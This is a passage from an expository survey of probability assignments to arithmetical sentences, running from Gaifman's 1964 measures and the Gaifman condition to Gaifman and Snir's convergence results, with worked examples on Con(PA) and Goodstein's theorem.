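# Probability Assignments to Arithmetical Sentences: From Gaifman to Logical Inductors

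## The problem of giving probabilities to arithmetical sentences

Arithmetic has a formal language for claims such as "17 is prime" or "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A probability assignment to arithmetical sentences gives each sentence of that language a number between 0 and 1, which represents how confident a reasoner is, or ought to be, that the sentence is true. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have been proposing and criticising such assignments since 1964, when the logician Haim Gaifman published a theory of probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. All these proposals face the difficulty that chance plays no part in whether an arithmetical sentence is true. Often a proof exists, though perhaps nobody is in a position to find it.

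Doubt about an arithmetical sentence differs from doubt about the weather or a coin. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate the difference with a computer whose program the reasoner knows. The reasoner may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss they did not see, and no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin landed. They may also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which they could work out by thinking but have not yet done.

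### Why the probability axioms leave no room for doubt about a calculation

Textbook probability theory assigns probabilities to events, which are sets of possible outcomes. A simple sum and a very hard theorem both hold in every possible outcome, so they are the same event and have the same probability. Assigning probabilities to sentences instead seems to avoid this, because two sentences can differ even when they hold in the same outcomes. The usual axioms carry over easily. No probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and if two sentences contradict each other, the probability that either holds is the sum of their probabilities.

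These axioms close the way out again. Suppose X implies Y. Then Y is equivalent to "X, or else Y without X", and the two halves of that sentence exclude each other, so

P(Y) = P(X) + P(Y and not X) ≥ P(X).

Now let X be the conjunction of the axioms that a mathematical proof uses, and let Y be the proof's last line. Anyone who is certain of the axioms must give Y probability 1, however long the proof is and whether or not anyone has found it. Logical omniscience means giving probability 1 to everything that follows logically from the axioms one accepts. An assignment is coherent if it obeys the probability axioms across logically related sentences and gives every theorem of the background theory probability 1. A coherent assignment is therefore logically omniscient. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a coherent reasoner has to be at least as sure of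 that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The standard defence of the axioms is Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti's Dutch book argument that people whose betting prices break the axioms will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone sells, for 10 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if the digit is a 7. If it is a 7, the seller was bound to lose 90 pence from the start. But a bookmaker can set out to exploit this only after computing the digit, and one who knows no more than the seller is far more likely to end up with a worthless ticket than a winning one. The argument shows that the seller is irrational by the standards of someone with unlimited computing power, but it is much less clear that it shows this by the standards of a person with an afternoon and a pencil.

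By 1950 the statistician I. J. Good had recognised that full coherence together with Bayes' theorem requires logical omniscience, and he proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited powers. In 1967 Leonard Savage raised the problem for his own theory, which ties a person's probabilities to the bets that person would accept. Under this theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must work the digit out first, even if the work costs more than the bet could win. Most people would instead bet at about one in ten, which seems reasonable but is a mistake according to the theory. Ian Hacking suggested in the same year that the rule should apply only once the reasoner has proved the implication, but this leaves open what the probabilities should be before then.

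A logically omniscient reasoner also learns nothing from a proof. Conditioning on a sentence T replaces P(X) by P(X and T)/P(T), which equals P(X) if T already has probability 1. Yet mathematicians do revise their opinions when a theorem is proved. Yitang Zhang proved in a 2014 paper that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they were tempted to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs lie at distance 2. A coherent reasoner whose axioms suffice for Zhang's theorem would already have been certain of it, so the proof would not have changed the probability it gave the conjecture.

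### Proof, truth and the arithmetical hierarchy

The background theory in most of this literature is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. It has a few axioms about addition and multiplication and infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property its language can express. A proof in PA is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines.

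An arithmetical sentence is true, whether or not it is provable, if it holds in the standard model, the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA also has nonstandard models, which satisfy the same axioms but contain further elements, each larger than every ordinary number. PA proves exactly the sentences that hold in all its models, so a true sentence that PA does not prove fails in some nonstandard model. The axioms of probability do not give the standard model special status, so a coherent assignment may put some or even all of its weight on nonstandard models.

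Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that true but unprovable sentences exist. If a theory is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has axioms that a machine could list, there is a sentence in its language that it can neither prove nor refute. It also cannot prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses its own consistency.

Every sentence of arithmetic has a code number, and Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. The ideal assignment, which gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood, therefore cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic. It cannot be computed either, because every computable function can be defined in that language.

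Logicians sort arithmetical sentences into a hierarchy by the quantifiers ("for every", "there is") in front of a property a machine can check. A Π1 sentence has the form "for every x, a checkable property holds". One counterexample refutes it, and if a counterexample exists, a long enough search will find it and PA will prove that it is one. No finite number of favourable cases establishes the sentence. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that a checkable property holds". A counterexample would be an x with no matching y, which would be hard to recognise because there are infinitely many candidates for y to rule out.

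Functions can be classified in a similar way. A function is computable if a program halts with the right value on every input. It is limit-computable, or Δ2 in the hierarchy's notation, if a program can produce, for each input, a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right value. There need not be a computable bound on when the guesses settle. For example, a program can start by guessing "no" when asked whether PA proves a given sentence, then search through all proofs and switch to "yes" if it finds a proof of the sentence. It changes its guess at most once and ends up correct, but someone watching a long run of "no" can never be sure that it won't switch later.

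No program can compute a coherent probability assignment over PA, even approximately. Such a program could separate the theorems of PA, which have probability 1, from the sentences PA refutes, which have probability 0, and a stronger form of Gödel's theorem shows that no program can do this. Some coherent assignments are computable in the limit, and several of the proposals are meant to produce one.

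### Three test sentences

Writers on this subject often illustrate it with famous conjectures. Garrabrant and colleagues, for example, open with the Riemann hypothesis and the twin prime conjecture. A proof can change a conjecture's status, so sentences whose status is fixed are safer tests of the proposals.

**Sentence A** is "2^400 − 593 is prime." The number has 121 digits. In principle, one could test whether it is prime by dividing it by every number up to its square root, but that would take about 10^60 divisions. *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (Rabin, 1980) uses a randomized test instead. To test a number n, it draws random numbers below n and checks each for a property that it can have only if n is composite. If n is composite, at least three quarters of the candidates have this property. The test can therefore err only by classifying a composite number as prime,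 and with k draws the probability of that is at most 1/4^k. A program using the test searched down from 2^400 and classified 2^400 − 593 as the largest prime below it. Each number the program found by such a search took minutes at most.

Rabin added that such a verdict is not a proof. He called it nonsensical to say, after 50 draws, that the number is prime with probability at least 1 − 1/2^100, because a number "is either prime or not", and held that the error rate is a property of the procedure. Programs now prove primality for numbers of this size in seconds, so A is a theorem of PA, and every coherent assignment gives it probability 1.

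We can still work out what a sensible person would have believed along the way. By the prime number theorem, about one number in 277 near 2^400 is prime. If a quick check finds no divisor below 1,000, the figure rises to about one in 22. Each random draw that finds no sign of compositeness then multiplies the odds that the number is prime by at least 4, so ten such draws bring them past 48,000 to 1. These figures are unobjectionable as frequencies among numbers of that size, but as degrees of belief in A itself they are all incoherent, even though they are exactly what Savage's bettor needs.

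**Sentence B** is Con(PA), the statement that no proof in PA ends in 0 = 1. Proofs have code numbers too, and a machine can check whether a given number codes a proof of 0 = 1, so B is a Π1 sentence. B is true because the axioms of PA hold of the ordinary numbers and 0 = 1 does not. Gerhard Gentzen published a more informative consistency proof in 1936. It uses induction along an infinite ordering called ε0, and PA cannot justify induction of that length. PA does not prove B, by Gödel's theorem, and it does not refute B either, since it proves no falsehoods.

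PA proves every instance of B: that 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, that 1 does not, and so on. A coherent assignment gives probability 1 to each of these instances and to any finite conjunction of them, but it can give B itself any probability from 0 to 1. This is possible because some nonstandard models of PA contain an element, larger than every ordinary number, that satisfies the formula for "code of a proof of 0 = 1".

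**Sentence C: Goodstein's theorem.** We write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents, and their exponents, in the same way. We then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Next we write the result in the same way using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it runs 4, 26, 41, 60 and keeps climbing for a very long time. It eventually reaches 0 after more than 2^402,653,211 steps, a number with over 121 million digits.

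Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this. The theorem has the Π2 form "for every starting number, there is a number of steps after which the sequence is 0." As with B, PA proves each instance, because a long enough computation would verify it, but a coherent assignment can still give the general statement a probability less than 1.

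B and C differ in the evidence that could count against them. If B were false, somebody could one day produce a proof of a contradiction in PA. Nobody could refute C by computing a Goodstein sequence that never ends, since a sequence that has climbed for a billion steps may still come down, as the one starting from 4 does. PA also proves that C implies B, so a coherent assignment can never give a higher probability to Goodstein's theorem than to the consistency of PA.

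### What to ask of each proposal

Coherence allows probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 for B and C but not for A. This may suit an account of what an ideal reasoner should think about questions PA leaves undecided, but it does not help someone who has not finished a calculation. A proposal that keeps full coherence therefore cannot solve the problem as Savage posed it.

Probability assignments also differ in what could compute them. An ordinary program might be enough, or it might take a program that keeps revising its guesses and never announces that it has finished, or nothing definable in arithmetic might be able to compute them. Garrabrant and colleagues list computability first among the properties that writers have wanted from a theory of this kind, and note that requiring it rules out at least one published proposal.

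Another problem is how to treat unprovable generalisations. An assignment is dogmatic if it gives probability 0 to a sentence that is consistent with its background assumptions. Conditioning can never correct this, because if P(B) = 0, then P(B and E) = 0 for any evidence E, and B stays at 0. Cromwell's law, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is the advice to reserve 0 and 1 for what is logically false or logically true. But avoiding 0 is a weak requirement. Most mathematicians are close to certain that PA is consistent, and we would like to know whether a proposal can bring a reasoner near that confidence in B, and in C, whose individual cases are much harder to check.

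The last problem is how beliefs change as proofs arrive. A reasoner may give A a probability of one in 277 on Monday and read a proof of it on Tuesday. Conditioning cannot describe this change if A had probability 1 from the start. To describe it, a proposal must allow theorems to start with probabilities below 1 and explain which of the probability axioms still hold before the proof is read.

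## Gaifman's 1964 measures on sentences and the Gaifman condition

In the 1940s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap started a programme to define probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. His languages had names for individuals and finitely many one-place predicates such as "is red", but no quantifiers, so they could not express "everything is red" when there were infinitely many individuals (Gaifman and Snir, 1982, *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*). Carnap also required symmetry: swapping one individual for another in a sentence must leave its probability unchanged. In *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, Gaifman (1964) dropped both restrictions, allowing every sentence of a first-order language, with quantifiers nested to any depth, and any probabilities that fit together logically. He then had to decide how the probability of a quantified sentence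 should depend on the probabilities of its instances.

### The condition

Gaifman used a set of individuals, called the domain, and a language with a name for each individual. His probabilities obey the usual axioms, so logically equivalent sentences are equally probable. If X and Y are equivalent, both contradict not-Y, and "X or not-Y" and "Y or not-Y" are both logical truths. Therefore P(X) and P(Y) both equal 1 − P(not-Y).

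To these axioms Gaifman added a condition on quantifiers. Write ∃x for "there is an x" and ∀x for "for every x". The Gaifman condition sets P(∃x A(x)) equal to the supremum of the probabilities of all finite disjunctions A(a) or A(b) or ... or A(k), where a, b, ..., k are names from the domain. The supremum is the smallest number that none of these probabilities exceeds. If the domain is the natural numbers, this becomes

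P(∃x A(x)) = lim P(A(0) or A(1) or ... or A(n)) as n → ∞.

Since ∀x A(x) denies that there is an x without A, the condition can equally take the form

P(∀x A(x)) = lim P(A(0) and A(1) and ... and A(n)) as n → ∞.

Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, prove that the two forms are equivalent for a logic much richer than Gaifman's.

The coherence axioms already imply that the probability of ∀x A(x) is at most the limit of the probabilities of finite conjunctions of its instances, because ∀x A(x) implies each of those conjunctions. The Gaifman condition adds that it is at least that limit. An existential sentence can still be more probable than every finite disjunction of its instances. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, "at least one of the first n tosses lands heads" has probability 1 − 1/2^n, which is always less than 1, while "some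 toss lands heads" has the limiting probability, 1.

### Measures on models

Each sentence corresponds to the set of models in which it is true. Equivalent sentences correspond to the same set, and sentences that contradict each other correspond to disjoint sets. A coherent probability on sentences is therefore also a measure on these sets, a function that gives each set a size so that the sizes of disjoint sets add up. Standard probability theory also requires countable additivity, which means that sizes add up even over an infinite sequence of disjoint sets.

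Suppose first that we admit all models, including those with unnamed elements. Countable additivity could then fail only if some infinite list of sentences had no common model while the probability of its finite parts stayed above some positive number. First-order logic is compact, so any list with no common model has a finite part with none, and that part has probability 0. Hutter and colleagues point out that countable additivity over all models therefore follows from compactness and does not require the Gaifman condition. The condition instead confines the probability to models in which every true existential sentence has a named witness.

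Gaifman's own models all share the given domain. He called his kind of assignment a measure-model, as Ackerman, Freer and Patel (2017) explain in *Countable infinitary theories admitting an invariant measure*. If the language and domain are countable and the assignment respects equality, it amounts to a probability distribution over ordinary models with that domain. P(X) is then the chance that X holds in a model drawn at random.

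Gaifman also examined how much of Carnap's symmetry could be kept. He showed that every countable first-order theory has a symmetric measure-model, though some theories have one only if different names may stand for the same thing. He left open which theories have one without this allowance, and Ackerman and colleagues answered the question 53 years later for countable languages and domains. Arithmetic needs the allowance. Exactly one individual is zero, so if different names stood for different individuals, the probabilities of "a is zero", "b is zero" and so on would have to sum to 1 over the whole domain. Symmetry would make these probabilities equal, and no number added to itself infinitely often gives 1. If different names must stand for different individuals, a probability for arithmetic therefore has to treat the individuals differently, and the obvious way is to name each number by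 its numeral.

### How the simplest sentences fix all the others

A quantifier-free sentence, such as "a is red and b is not", is about finitely many named individuals. Gaifman proved that a coherent assignment to these sentences extends to the whole language in exactly one way that satisfies his condition.

There is at most one extension. Every sentence is equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front, and equivalent sentences have the same probability, so we only need to consider sentences of that form. If A has no quantifiers, then every disjunction of instances of A(x) is quantifier-free, so we already know its probability. By the condition, P(∃x A(x)) is the supremum of these probabilities. Subtracting P(∃x not A(x)) from 1 gives P(∀x A(x)). A row of quantifiers of one kind, such as ∃x∃y, works the same way, with pairs of names instead of single names.

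Now take ∃x∀y A(x, y). Here the condition needs the probabilities of disjunctions such as

∀y A(a, y) or ∀y A(b, y).

Moving the quantifiers to the front turns this sentence into the equivalent ∀y∀z (A(a, y) or A(b, z)), whose quantifiers are all of one kind, so we already know its probability. P(∃x∀y A(x, y)) is the supremum of the probabilities of all such disjunctions, and subtracting from 1 gives the probabilities of sentences that begin with ∀x∃y. The same renaming of variables works at each further alternation of quantifiers, and since every sentence has finitely many, the procedure determines the probability of every sentence.

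Gaifman and Snir also show that an extension exists when the domain is countable and the language has no function symbols. They treat each atomic sentence (such as "a is red") as a separate yes-or-no question, so any set of answers describes a model with the given domain. By compactness, there is then a countably additive measure on these models. Since ∃x A(x) holds in each model exactly when some instance does, countable additivity implies the Gaifman condition. The condition also makes sense for uncountable domains, but there it no longer reduces to countable additivity, and it leads to measures that the standard constructions of measure theory do not produce.

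In *Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas* (1966), Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended the theory to an infinitary logic, in which a single formula may join countably many others by "and" or "or". They referred to the condition as Gaifman's; he had first stated it in a 1960 conference abstract. In their logic, "A(0) and A(1) and A(2) and ..." is one sentence, and one can require directly that its probability be the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts. "Every x is 0, or 1, or 2, or ..." is also a sentence. Anyone who gives it probability 1 must give ∀x A(x) the same probability as the infinite conjunction of its instances, as the Gaifman condition requires. No sentence of first-order arithmetic, or even infinite set of sentences, has this effect, because some nonstandard models satisfy every first-order sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers. In first-order arithmetic,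 one therefore has to impose the condition on the probabilities separately.

### Arithmetic without the condition

Suppose now that the language is that of arithmetic, with the numerals as names, and that every theorem of PA must have probability 1. Without the Gaifman condition, sentence B, which expresses the consistency of PA, can have any probability from 0 to 1.

Since PA does not prove B, there is a nonstandard model in which B fails. Call that model M, and call the standard model N. For any r from 0 to 1, define

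P(X) = r × [X holds in N] + (1 − r) × [X holds in M],

where a bracket counts as 1 if X holds in the model and as 0 if it does not. Theorems of PA hold in both models, so they get r + (1 − r) = 1. Contradictory sentences never hold in the same model, so their probabilities add as they should. P is therefore coherent, and since B holds in N and fails in M, P(B) = r.

Let B(n) be the instance "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Every finite conjunction of these instances has probability 1, so the limit of these probabilities is also 1, but P(B) is r. The difference, 1 − r, is the weight on M, where the supposed code of a proof is a nonstandard element, so none of the instances applies to it. Because every B(n) already has probability 1, conditioning on any finite number of them leaves the probability of B at r.

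The probability of sentence C, Goodstein's theorem, is nearly as unconstrained. C fails in M, because PA proves that C implies B. There is also a model of PA in which B holds and C fails, because PA with B as an extra axiom cannot prove C. PA proves that C implies the consistency of this enlarged theory, which by Gödel's theorem the theory cannot prove itself. If N has weight r, this further model has weight s and M has the rest, then P(C) = r and P(B) = r + s, so any pair of values is coherent as long as P(C) is no greater than P(B). A reasoner could be 99 per cent sure that PA is consistent and 1 per cent sure of Goodstein's theorem while being certain of every instance of both.

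### Arithmetic with the condition

The Gaifman condition removes all of this freedom. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove by induction on the arithmetical hierarchy that a coherent probability over PA that satisfies the condition gives every true arithmetical sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0. (Their statement of the theorem mistakenly uses a product instead of a sum in the additivity axiom.)

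A finite calculation can settle sentences such as "2 + 3 = 5", the instances B(n), and sentence A about the primality of 2^400 − 593. PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so coherence alone gives the true ones probability 1 and the false ones probability 0.

Next, suppose that each instance A(0), A(1), A(2), ... of a formula has its truth value as its probability. If ∃x A(x) is true, then A(k) is true for some number k and has probability 1. Every disjunction that includes A(k) then has probability 1, and so does ∃x A(x). If ∃x A(x) is false, every instance is false and has probability 0. The probability of a finite disjunction is at most the sum of the probabilities of its disjuncts, so every finite disjunction of instances has probability 0. Their supremum, which is the probability of ∃x A(x), is therefore 0. The same reasoning gives the probability of ∃x not A(x), and subtracting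 that from 1 gives the probability of ∀x A(x). Repeating this step covers sentences with any number of quantifiers.

Mercier and colleagues start the induction one level higher, with sentences of the form "there is an x with a checkable property", and rely on the fact that PA proves all the true ones. Their argument does not cover the false ones, and PA cannot refute some of these, such as not-B. Only the Gaifman condition gives such sentences probability 0, so the induction must start at the lower level.

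Each B(n) has probability 1, so every finite conjunction of them does too. Under the Gaifman condition, P(B) is the limit of these conjunctions' probabilities, so P(B) = 1. The only mixture of N and M that satisfies the condition is therefore the one that puts no weight on M.

C has two quantifiers, and we start with the inner one. Let C(m) be "there is a number of steps after which the sequence starting from m is 0". For m = 4 this number, k, is enormous, but a finite calculation still verifies the sentence "the sequence starting from 4 is 0 after k steps". That sentence therefore has probability 1, and so does C(4), which follows from it. The same argument works for every other m. All finite conjunctions of the C(m) then have probability 1, so the Gaifman condition gives P(C) = 1. Only the outer quantifier needs the condition, because PA proves each C(m) separately.

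This calculation gives no reason to believe Goodstein's theorem. We could say "the same holds for every other starting number" only because we already knew from Goodstein's proof that every sequence reaches 0. For a sentence whose truth value is unknown, the induction shows that its probability is 0 or 1, but not which.

The resulting assignment gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0, so by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic can define it. Mercier and colleagues extend the conclusion to languages that add further predicates to arithmetic. Limit-computable functions are all definable in arithmetic, so these probabilities are not limit-computable either. Conditioning is also useless, since conditioning on a true sentence changes nothing and conditioning on a false one would mean dividing by 0.

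### Does a fixed domain already entail the condition?

Writers on probabilities over sentences have commonly imposed the Gaifman condition and also fixed the domain, admitting only models in which every element has a name. Mercier and colleagues argue that fixing the domain makes the condition redundant. They start with a probability that is coherent relative to these models, meaning that a sentence true in all of them has probability 1, and the probability of a disjunction is the sum of the probabilities of its two disjuncts if none of the models satisfies both. They turn this probability into a countably additive measure on the models. In each model, ∃x A(x) holds exactly when A(c) holds for some name c, so the set of models satisfying ∃x A(x) is the union of the sets satisfying its instances. By countable additivity, the measure of this union is the supremum of the measures of the finite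 unions, as the Gaifman condition requires.

For arithmetic on its own, the conclusion is correct and easier to prove. The only model of PA in which numerals name every element is the standard model. If we admit only this model, "true in every admissible model" means "true", so B and C have probability 1.

The proof has a gap for languages with further predicates. Mercier and colleagues credit the countably additive measure to Gaifman and Snir, who derive it only for probabilities that already satisfy the Gaifman condition, or from values on quantifier-free sentences. Coherence alone does not guarantee such a measure. Suppose a lottery has one ticket for each natural number, "some ticket wins" has probability 1, and "ticket n wins" has probability 0 for every n. No model with the fixed domain makes the first sentence true and all the others false, but for any finite set of tickets there is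 a model in which a later ticket wins. A standard argument then extends these values to a probability on all sentences that is coherent relative to the fixed-domain models but violates the Gaifman condition. De Finetti, who rejected countable additivity as an axiom, was willing to accept such lotteries. Mercier and colleagues remark in a footnote that the dispute about countable additivity is not relevant to their axioms, but their proof has to assume countable additivity, because a fixed domain does not entail the Gaifman condition without it.

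### Whether to accept the fixed domain

Mercier and colleagues first argue for the assumption, though they eventually drop it. Inductive logic has traditionally dealt with individuals observed one after another, so "all swans are white" means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. An empiricist may hold that no uncertainty about a generalisation should remain once every observation is in. Someone who believes in uncountably many individuals can say that inductive logic only has to help with those we encounter, which form a sequence. Statisticians also use sequences to define the long-run behaviour of their methods.

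The case looks even stronger in arithmetic, because we know what the quantifiers are meant to range over. B is about proofs, and proofs are finite. The element of M that satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1" is not an ordinary number, and nobody could write out the proof it supposedly codes, even with unlimited time and paper. Someone who lowers their confidence in B because such models exist seems to be judging a claim about something other than actual proofs.

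The main objection is that the resulting probabilities are inaccessible. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic to have a language rich enough for science and thought of the logic as a design for a learning machine. Mercier and colleagues take this to mean that its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. But a language rich enough for science includes arithmetic, and with the domain fixed, no machine can compute the probabilities. Mercier and colleagues also observe that the picture of individuals arriving in sequence omits evidence that itself involves quantifiers, such as the observed rate of acceleration between two celestial bodies at a given time.

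A fixed domain also rules out doubt about whether PA is consistent, which some mathematicians have had. Edward Nelson suspected that PA is inconsistent, and in 2011 he announced a proof, which he withdrew within days after Terence Tao found an error. Nelson's worry was about ordinary finite proofs, not nonstandard models. But PA proves every true instance of B, so a coherent probability can represent uncertainty about B only by putting weight on nonstandard models. The Gaifman condition forbids this, so it allows no doubt about B.

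The condition seems right as an account of what arithmetical sentences mean, but a reasoner who followed it would have to believe every true arithmetical sentence and no false ones. Mercier and colleagues drop the condition and require coherence only with what PA proves, as Demski's prior does. This makes limit-computable probabilities possible. Gaifman and Snir keep the condition but allow uncertainty by adding predicates whose instances arithmetic does not settle.

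## Gaifman and Snir: probabilities over arithmetic with empirical predicates

In 1982 Gaifman returned to probabilities on sentences, working with the computer scientist Marc Snir. They kept the Gaifman condition, under which every purely arithmetical sentence has probability 1 or 0. They allowed for uncertainty by adding vocabulary for matters that arithmetic does not settle, such as the results of coin tosses. Their theory uses arithmetic to help state hypotheses about those matters.

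### Worlds that share their arithmetic

The arithmetical part of the language has numerals, addition, multiplication and possibly other symbols with a fixed meaning. The empirical part has finitely many predicates or function symbols whose extension is left open. In the simplest case there is one empirical predicate, H, and H(n) means that toss n lands heads. A world specifies whether H(n) holds for each n, so here a world is an infinite sequence of heads and tails. All worlds have the ordinary natural numbers as their domain, and the same arithmetical sentences are true in all of them.

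Empirical predicates can describe more than coin tosses. A two-place predicate meaning "measurement u is less than the fraction v" describes a sequence of real numbers, and similar encodings describe the continuous path of a particle. Because the language also contains arithmetic, it can express elaborate hypotheses, for instance that toss n lands heads exactly when n is prime, or that the proportion of heads approaches one half.

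Gaifman and Snir call a sentence valid if it is true in every world. Their definition of a probability keeps the 1964 conditions, including the Gaifman condition, but replaces logical truth with validity. Every valid sentence has probability 1, sentences that have the same truth value in every world are equally probable, and probabilities add for sentences that are never true in the same world.

An arithmetical sentence has the same truth value in every world, so every true one is valid and has probability 1, even without the Gaifman condition. All three test sentences (the primality of 2^400 − 593, the consistency of PA and Goodstein's theorem) therefore start at probability 1, and no evidence about the tosses can change that.

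For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the probability that k given tosses land heads and l other given tosses land tails is p^k(1 − p)^l. These probabilities determine the probability of every other sentence. For example, suppose p is strictly between 0 and 1. The sentence "infinitely many tosses land heads" means "for every n, some toss after toss n lands heads". The probability of at least one head among the k tosses after toss n is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This tends to 1 as k grows, so by the Gaifman condition "some toss after toss n lands heads" has probability 1. Finite conjunctions of such sentences also have probability 1, so by the Gaifman condition again, the whole sentence has probability 1. The sentence "every prime-numbered toss lands heads" has probability 0, because the probability that the first k prime-numbered tosses all land heads is p^k, which tends to 0 as k grows.

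The theory takes the truth values of arithmetical sentences as given, even when they are combined with empirical sentences. If G is an arithmetical sentence and toss 0 lands heads with probability p, then "toss 0 lands heads, and G" has probability p if G is true and 0 if G is false. Someone who does not know whether G is true therefore cannot tell which of these probabilities the combined sentence has.

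### Convergence to the truth

A prior is the probability that a person assigns before seeing any evidence. Suppose Ann believes that a coin is either fair or two-headed, and gives each possibility probability 1/2. After n heads in a row, her probability that every toss lands heads is 2^n/(2^n + 1), which is about 0.999 for n = 10. A single tail would reduce it to 0. Ben considers the same two possibilities but gives the two-headed coin a prior of only 1/100. His probability that every toss lands heads is 0.91 after ten heads and 0.9999 after twenty. Cara is certain that the coin is fair, so she gives "every toss lands heads" probability 0 and will never raise it, however many heads she sees.

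Gaifman and Snir prove a general theorem about such cases, provided that the evidence eventually distinguishes any two worlds, as the full list of toss results does. The first part of the theorem concerns a single prior. With probability 1, the conditional probability of any sentence of the language given the evidence tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false, however many quantifiers the sentence has.

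The second part concerns two people whose priors give probability 0 to exactly the same sets of worlds, as Ann's and Ben's do. With probability 1, the largest difference between their probabilities, taken over all sentences, shrinks to 0 as evidence comes in. This holds even for predictions that never settle down, such as the probability of heads on the next toss, which may swing up and down forever if the results form a pattern.

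The proof uses the fact that a person's present probability for a sentence is the average of the probabilities they might have after the next observation, weighted by how likely they think each observation is. A sequence of probabilities with this property is a martingale. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale converges with probability 1 if it stays within fixed bounds, as probabilities do because they lie between 0 and 1. Here the sequence converges to the truth because the complete evidence determines the world. Convergence to the truth also holds when the choice of what to test next depends on earlier observations, as in many scientific investigations.

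"With probability 1" here means probability 1 according to the prior. Cara, too, is certain that her opinions will converge to the truth. They will not if every toss lands heads, but she gave that world probability 0. Gaifman and Snir therefore call the theorem an "inner justification", which does not justify any particular prior. They add that without further assumptions nobody can estimate how long convergence will take.

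Philosophers have since argued over whether such theorems count for or against the view that rational people update by conditioning. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) imagines an observer who sees heads and tails one at a time and wants to know whether the sequence is eventually constant. The observer has put some probability on each eventually constant sequence and the rest on a fair coin. Suppose they see heads until they think "eventually constant" more likely than not, then an irregular stretch until they think it less likely than not, then heads again, and so on. This sequence is not eventually constant, but their opinion never settles. Belot calls an observer open-minded about the question if, after any finite run of results, further results could still move their probability to the other side of one half. He proves that the sequences on which such an observer converges to the truth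 form a "meagre" set, which topologists regard as negligible. Yet by the theorem the observer must be certain of converging to the truth, which Belot considers a form of arrogance.

Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that nobody observes an infinite sequence. If a prior gives every finite run of results a positive probability, then each run can continue into a sequence on which the observer succeeds and into one on which they fail, so no observation could reveal which kind they face. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, points out that Belot's argument does not work against people who reject countable additivity, but this reply is unavailable here because the Gaifman condition makes every prior countably additive. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, later took the central issue to be that some hypotheses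 may be beyond the reach of any finite investigation, and argued that standard probability theory cannot represent this adequately. Belot's examples do not refute Gaifman and Snir's claims, since an inner justification leaves open how the observer will fare in worlds with prior probability 0, but they make it harder to cite the theorem as a reason for confidence in one's own prior.

### Measuring the complexity of a prior

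How open-minded a prior can be depends on how hard it is to compute, so Gaifman and Snir needed a way to measure that difficulty. They could not measure it by the complexity of the prior as a function on all sentences, because Tarski's theorem implies that no such function is definable, not even the prior for a fair coin.

They therefore looked only at elementary empirical sentences, which combine simple empirical claims with "and", "or" and "not", as in "toss 3 lands heads and toss 8 does not". As in the 1964 theory, the probabilities of these sentences determine all the others. Gaifman and Snir call a prior definable if some arithmetical formula gives, for every elementary sentence and every n, a fraction within 1/n of its probability. The prior is computable if a program can produce these fractions. The prior for a coin with bias p is computable whenever p is, and so are most of the priors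 that statisticians use.

Probabilities of quantified sentences are harder to compute. Suppose the prior is computable and we want the probability of a Π1 sentence such as "every prime-numbered toss lands heads". A program can compute the probability that the first n instances all hold. As n grows, these values decrease to the probability of the full sentence, but in general the program cannot compute how far they are from it. The probabilities of Π1 sentences are therefore limit-computable. A Π2 sentence requires a second limit. Gaifman and Snir prove that, for sentences with any fixed number of quantifier alternations, a definable prior has definable probabilities, but the defining formula becomes more complex as that number grows, and no single formula works for all sentences.

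### The price of an open mind

Gaifman and Snir call a sentence consistent if it is true in at least one world, and a prior dogmatic to the extent that it gives consistent sentences probability 0. Sentence B states that PA is consistent. Its negation is consistent with PA but true in no world, so they do not count giving it probability 0 as dogmatic. Their results concern dogmatism about the empirical predicates.

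Even a sensible-looking prior can be badly dogmatic. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every bias of an unknown coin as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, this prior gives heads on the next toss probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the results alternate, starting with heads. Heads and tails are then level before each head, and heads are one ahead before each tail, so the prior gives each head probability 1/2 and each tail less than 1/2, however long the pattern continues. It gives the first twenty results together a probability of about one in 3.9 million, which is lower than their probability under a fair coin, and it gives "the results alternate forever" probability 0.

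We could repair this by reserving some probability for alternation. But in 1963 Putnam had given a diagonal argument that constructs, for any prior, a sequence that defeats it. Each toss is assigned a result to which the prior gives probability at most 1/2, given the earlier results.

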